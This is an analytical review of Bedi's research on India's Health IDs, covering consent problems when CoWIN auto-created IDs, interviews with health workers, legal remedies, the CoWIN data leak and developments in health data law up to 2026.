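When the facial recognition paper came out in August 2021, Bedi was starting a study that asked health workers how the government's digital systems worked in practice. CIS posted it in July 2022 as *Deployment of Digital Health Policies and Technologies*. Bedi wrote it alone, and Mohandas was one of three reviewers.

Much of the report concerns the National Digital Health Mission, the government programme that issues Health IDs. The prime minister launched it in August 2020. It is meant to let doctors, with the patient's consent, see records from other hospitals and laboratories. The government first tried it in six union territories, regions directly under the central government. In September 2021 it extended the programme nationwide and renamed it the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission.

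### How an optional number became hard to avoid

Bedi had already written about Health IDs in July 2021, in an article that the Centre for Internet and Society published as *Health IDs: Voluntary or Mandatory?* Privacy International, a British charity, names her as the writer in the extract it published, *Health IDs in India*. The government's policy said that nobody had to have a Health ID. Her article and the later report describe how people could get one anyway, just by being vaccinated:

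1. From March 2021 people had to register on CoWIN to get a vaccine.
2. The health ministry had let the portal check identities with Aadhaar. The Caravan, a magazine, reported that one man at first refused to give his Aadhaar details but gave in after waiting for hours.
3. CoWIN created a Health ID from the Aadhaar details. No separate form asked whether the person wanted one.
4. The number appeared on the vaccination certificate. People had a right to deactivate it, but nobody told them so.

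CoWIN's privacy policy described the Health ID as "purely optional". For the first three months of compulsory registration, however, the site had no privacy policy of its own and linked instead to the mission's general data policy. It got its own policy only after the Delhi High Court intervened on 2 June 2021. Those months coincided with India's second wave of COVID-19, when few people could safely put off a vaccine over a privacy objection.

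People in the pilot territories who applied for a Health ID directly saw a consent page, so the government had a form it could have shown to everyone on CoWIN. In November 2021 the health ministry told Parliament that CoWIN sought and recorded consent, and it reproduced the wording. Bedi replies that this text appeared only on the vaccination staff's screens, but she does not explain how she established this. If she is right, the ministry could have a record of consent from people who neither saw the question nor had it read to them.

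Bedi's evidence about CoWIN came from press reports. An official circular from Puducherry, one of the pilot territories, is firmer evidence of pressure to enrol. According to The News Minute's *Privacy concerns loom as Union govt begins Health ID enrolment in Puducherry*, the school education department told schools in January 2021 to have parents create Health IDs for their children and families. It set a target of 100% registration by 8 February and told schools to print the ID numbers on pupils' identity cards. The circular did not mention that enrolment was voluntary, so parents who received it would have had little reason to think they could refuse, though it does not prove that any school punished a family for refusing.

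### The interviews

For the 2022 report, Bedi reviewed government documents, app privacy policies, press articles and other groups' research. Most of the state and city pandemic apps were no longer in the app store or had not been updated since June 2020. One of Karnataka's apps had no privacy policy of its own. It had required people in quarantine to upload a selfie every hour from 7 am to 9 pm so that officials could check their location.

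She and her colleagues carried out the interviews between August and November 2021 in Chhattisgarh, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand. They chose these states because only about 30% of people there had internet access. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and several took place by telephone because of the pandemic. The report gives the number of interviewees as 13, but its own list adds up to at least 16:

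- six ASHAs (accredited social health activists), who connect villages with the health system;
- two workers from a government programme for young children;
- an auxiliary nurse midwife, a senior medical officer and a hospital data-entry operator;
- three health activists;
- two village heads.

With either number, the interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. None of the interviewees were chosen because they were patients, which is a pity when so much of the study is about patients' consent.

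The ASHAs complained mostly about pay. The government classes them as volunteers and gave them an incentive of 2,000 rupees a month (about $27 at the time). It had advised states to add 1,000 rupees for COVID-19 duty, but according to press reports several states had not paid it. Some ASHAs also said that people who did not want to be vaccinated had got angry at them. The midwife, who worked in Chhattisgarh, had to buy her own smartphone, SIM card and internet access to use CoWIN, and risked losing part of her salary if the work went badly.

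She had received one training session on the portal. Bedi writes in her summary that frontline workers got little or no training on CoWIN. This is less serious than it seems, because several ASHAs said their job was to inform people and take them to the vaccination centre, where somebody else registered them.

Staff usually registered people on paper, and a data-entry operator typed the details into CoWIN later. An officer at a rural health centre in Jharkhand said the centre had a single operator for this work. Internet connections in the villages were so poor that operators often had to travel to another office to upload the forms. As a result, some certificates came late or contained mistakes, and CoWIN still listed some vaccinated people as unvaccinated.

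Yet several of the people Bedi quotes said that digitisation itself caused few problems. Activists in Jharkhand and Madhya Pradesh blamed most of the trouble on vaccine shortages. In Jharkhand, fear of vaccination and a lack of doctors and hospital beds also mattered more than the software.

This is partly because patients there could often avoid using the software. Chhattisgarh accepted people without an online booking as soon as vaccination opened to adults under 45, and Jharkhand also did so before the central government allowed it. Madhya Pradesh at first required online registration, ran into problems and dropped the requirement in June 2021. Ganesan (2022) reports in *Human Rights Implications of the Digital Revolution in Health Care in India* that insisting on registration through CoWIN delayed vaccination in places with poor internet. The two accounts are consistent, since online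 registration does much less harm if a clerk can complete it afterwards.

The government had also suggested that people without internet access register at common service centres, which provide online services in villages. Bedi's interviewees said people rarely did. Ganesan cites a May 2021 report that a network of 400,000 centres had registered about 430,000 people, or roughly one per centre. Another report from the same period gave a much lower figure.

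Chhattisgarh had tried its own portal, CG Teeka, which did not require a phone number. It lasted about a month before the state merged it with CoWIN. An activist who had booked her first dose through CG Teeka could not get her second until a data-entry officer re-entered the first. She said that people without a receipt had much more difficulty, because other vaccination centres could not see the old records.

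Bedi also asked ASHAs and village heads in Chhattisgarh and Madhya Pradesh about press reports that some other states had ASHAs install an app that let senior officials track their location. The people she asked said that the government had not given them phones or asked them to download anything. She concludes that such surveillance was probably confined to a few states.

The interviews best support her complaint about consent where they cover Health IDs. Her interviewees generally did not know about the IDs, and the doctors who did could not say what they were for, so staff could hardly have explained them to others. Some of this ignorance is unsurprising, because the national launch came halfway through the fieldwork. But The News Minute had reported that health workers who registered for their own vaccinations with Aadhaar received Health IDs automatically, so some interviewees may have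 had one without knowing it.

Bedi's proposals are sensible but modest. She recommends periodic evaluation of the mission and more field research on internet access and digital literacy. Elsewhere she writes that digitising health care across India is "not feasible" given the differences in internet access, but a few interviews in three poorly connected states cannot establish that. More government spending could fix the problems her interviewees described, such as too few operators and no money for phones.

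### What a patient could enforce

Bedi raised a constitutional objection in her 2021 article, and her report adds the practical objection that a policy gives patients no legal rights to rely on if something goes wrong. Indian courts mostly do not enforce policies, although they may intervene when a policy is arbitrary or violates fundamental rights.

If a clinic shares a patient's psychiatric records with an employer, the mission's policy lets the patient complain to an officer appointed by the clinic and, if that fails, to an officer of the mission. The policy provides no further appeal. The National Health Authority, which runs the mission, was also to regulate it and decide disputes. An official blueprint had recommended in 2019 that the mission have legal backing and separate arms for regulation and operations. By contrast, Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 sets out the duties of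 whoever operates the country's national records system.

Bedi uses ration cards to show what a statute can add. States issued the cards under government orders until the National Food Security Act, 2013, strengthened people's right to subsidised food and gave them a way to complain if officials refused it.

Her argument is persuasive, but patients still had the constitutional right to privacy, and the Delhi High Court's intervention over CoWIN shows that a court could act without a data protection statute. But few patients can afford to go to a High Court, so a cheap complaints procedure with legal force would help many more of them.

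A statute can also come too late. Aadhaar ran for seven years before Parliament passed an Act for it, and by then many offices were demanding the number. Bedi feared that the same would happen with Health IDs. A law passed afterwards might then do little more than approve what officials had already made people accept.

She also worried about who could use the data. The policy allowed organisations to use anonymised records for research, policymaking and "any other purpose" the National Health Authority specified. A draft health privacy law from 2018, which the government never introduced in Parliament, would have barred the sharing of even anonymised data with insurers and drug companies. By May 2022, 40 outside apps had joined the mission and could create Health IDs. A study by Radhika Radhakrishnan, which Bedi cites, found that health workers sometimes chose passwords for patients who found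 it difficult to do so themselves.

A loss of privacy can harm patients' health as well as embarrass them. In 2015 India's AIDS control agency began urging states to collect the Aadhaar numbers of people with HIV, so that patients could claim benefits more easily. According to Bedi, several patients stopped taking their medicines because they feared that someone would discover their identity. This is the best reason in the report for taking consent seriously, since a health record system is supposed to help patients get treatment.

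### The CoWIN leak and later work with Mohandas

In June 2023 a Telegram bot was giving out Aadhaar and passport numbers that appeared to come from CoWIN. In their article for The Quint, Mohandas and Bedi connected the leak with a cyberattack in late 2022 on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, which had compromised the data of 30 to 40 million patients. They complained that the government's recent health data policies did not mention CoWIN or refer to earlier policies, so hospitals could not easily tell which policy to follow.

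They also criticised the data protection bill then under discussion for removing the category of sensitive data, which meant that a hospital would not have to protect a diagnosis more carefully than a shop protects a delivery address. They did think the bill's proposed fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million) for failing to take reasonable security measures would make organisations take security more seriously.

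The IT ministry said that nobody had directly breached CoWIN and that the data seemed to come from an earlier intrusion, according to CyberPeace's *CoWIN Data Breach*. The Probe reported that the police later alleged that brothers had used their mother's CoWIN ID. But investigators found that the brothers had obtained only a few people's data, all from Bihar, which does not explain a leak on this scale. Mohandas and Bedi were right to ask for the official technical findings, because an old intrusion and a misused login need different fixes.

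The two had worked together on health data before, writing an article in February 2022 for the news site Medianama about the Data Protection Bill, 2021. The bill left it unclear whether a Health ID counted as health data. In her own 2024 paper, Mohandas noted that people could delete a Health ID but had very little information about whether this would delete all the data connected with it.

Consent came up again at the roundtables that Bedi and Mohandas held in 2024. Participants said hospitals often gave patients a form and no real choice but to sign it. They wanted patients to be able to agree to an operation without also agreeing to let a company train artificial intelligence on their records. Some thought existing professional rules might be enough, since doctors who break them can lose their licences. Others replied that many of the companies now collecting health data either employ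 no doctors who are subject to those rules or follow guidelines that are not binding.

Bedi and Mohandas recommend adding health provisions to the 2023 Act in the short term, and a separate health data law with its own regulator in the long term. The long-term recommendation is a little surprising, because their participants had not agreed on a separate law and they conclude that more research is needed on whether one is feasible. The short-term proposal is easier to defend because it would restore some of the lost protection without waiting for another law.

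### Health IDs and health data law in 2025 and 2026

Bedi warned in 2021 that hasty implementation could undermine trust and lead to low uptake. Uptake has not been low when measured by accounts. India had more than 930 million Health ID accounts by July 2026, equal to well over half its population, according to official figures in IANS's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026). But this figure is a poor measure of trust if some people did not know they were opening an account.

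The accounts had about 1.04 billion linked records, slightly more than one each on average. Many people with a Health ID must therefore have little or no medical history connected to it. The government maintains that the system links records with the patient's consent, IANS reports. It has also relaunched Aarogya Setu, the pandemic contact-tracing app, as a health app that people can use to create a Health ID.

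Patients do use the number to register at hospitals. By August 2026, a service that lets them scan a code instead of queuing to give their details had handled 250 million outpatient registrations, according to *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026). Nearly 400,000 patients a day were using it. The service saves patients time at the front desk, but that is a much smaller achievement than giving doctors a complete medical history.

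Hindustan Times' *Centre push for wider adoption of ABHA accounts* (2026) reported in September that government officials were seeking "wider adoption and saturation" of ABHA accounts. The same week, Deccan Chronicle's *ABHA Registration Adds To Dearth Of Doctors Crisis In Govt Hospitals* (2026) reported that Aadhaar-linked registration in Tamil Nadu's government hospitals had drawn attention to a staff shortage that doctors said had lasted nearly ten years. Health workers there were demanding permanent posts and equal pay. Bedi's interviewees had described similar problems in 2021, in states with far worse internet access.

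The 2023 Act still has no separate category for health data. The government can impose extra duties on organisations that handle sensitive data, but only after designating them by notification. When Bedi and Mohandas reported in February 2025, no specific law regulated digital health, and the 2011 rules on sensitive data still applied to companies. Most of the Act's duties will apply to hospitals and health apps from May 2027.
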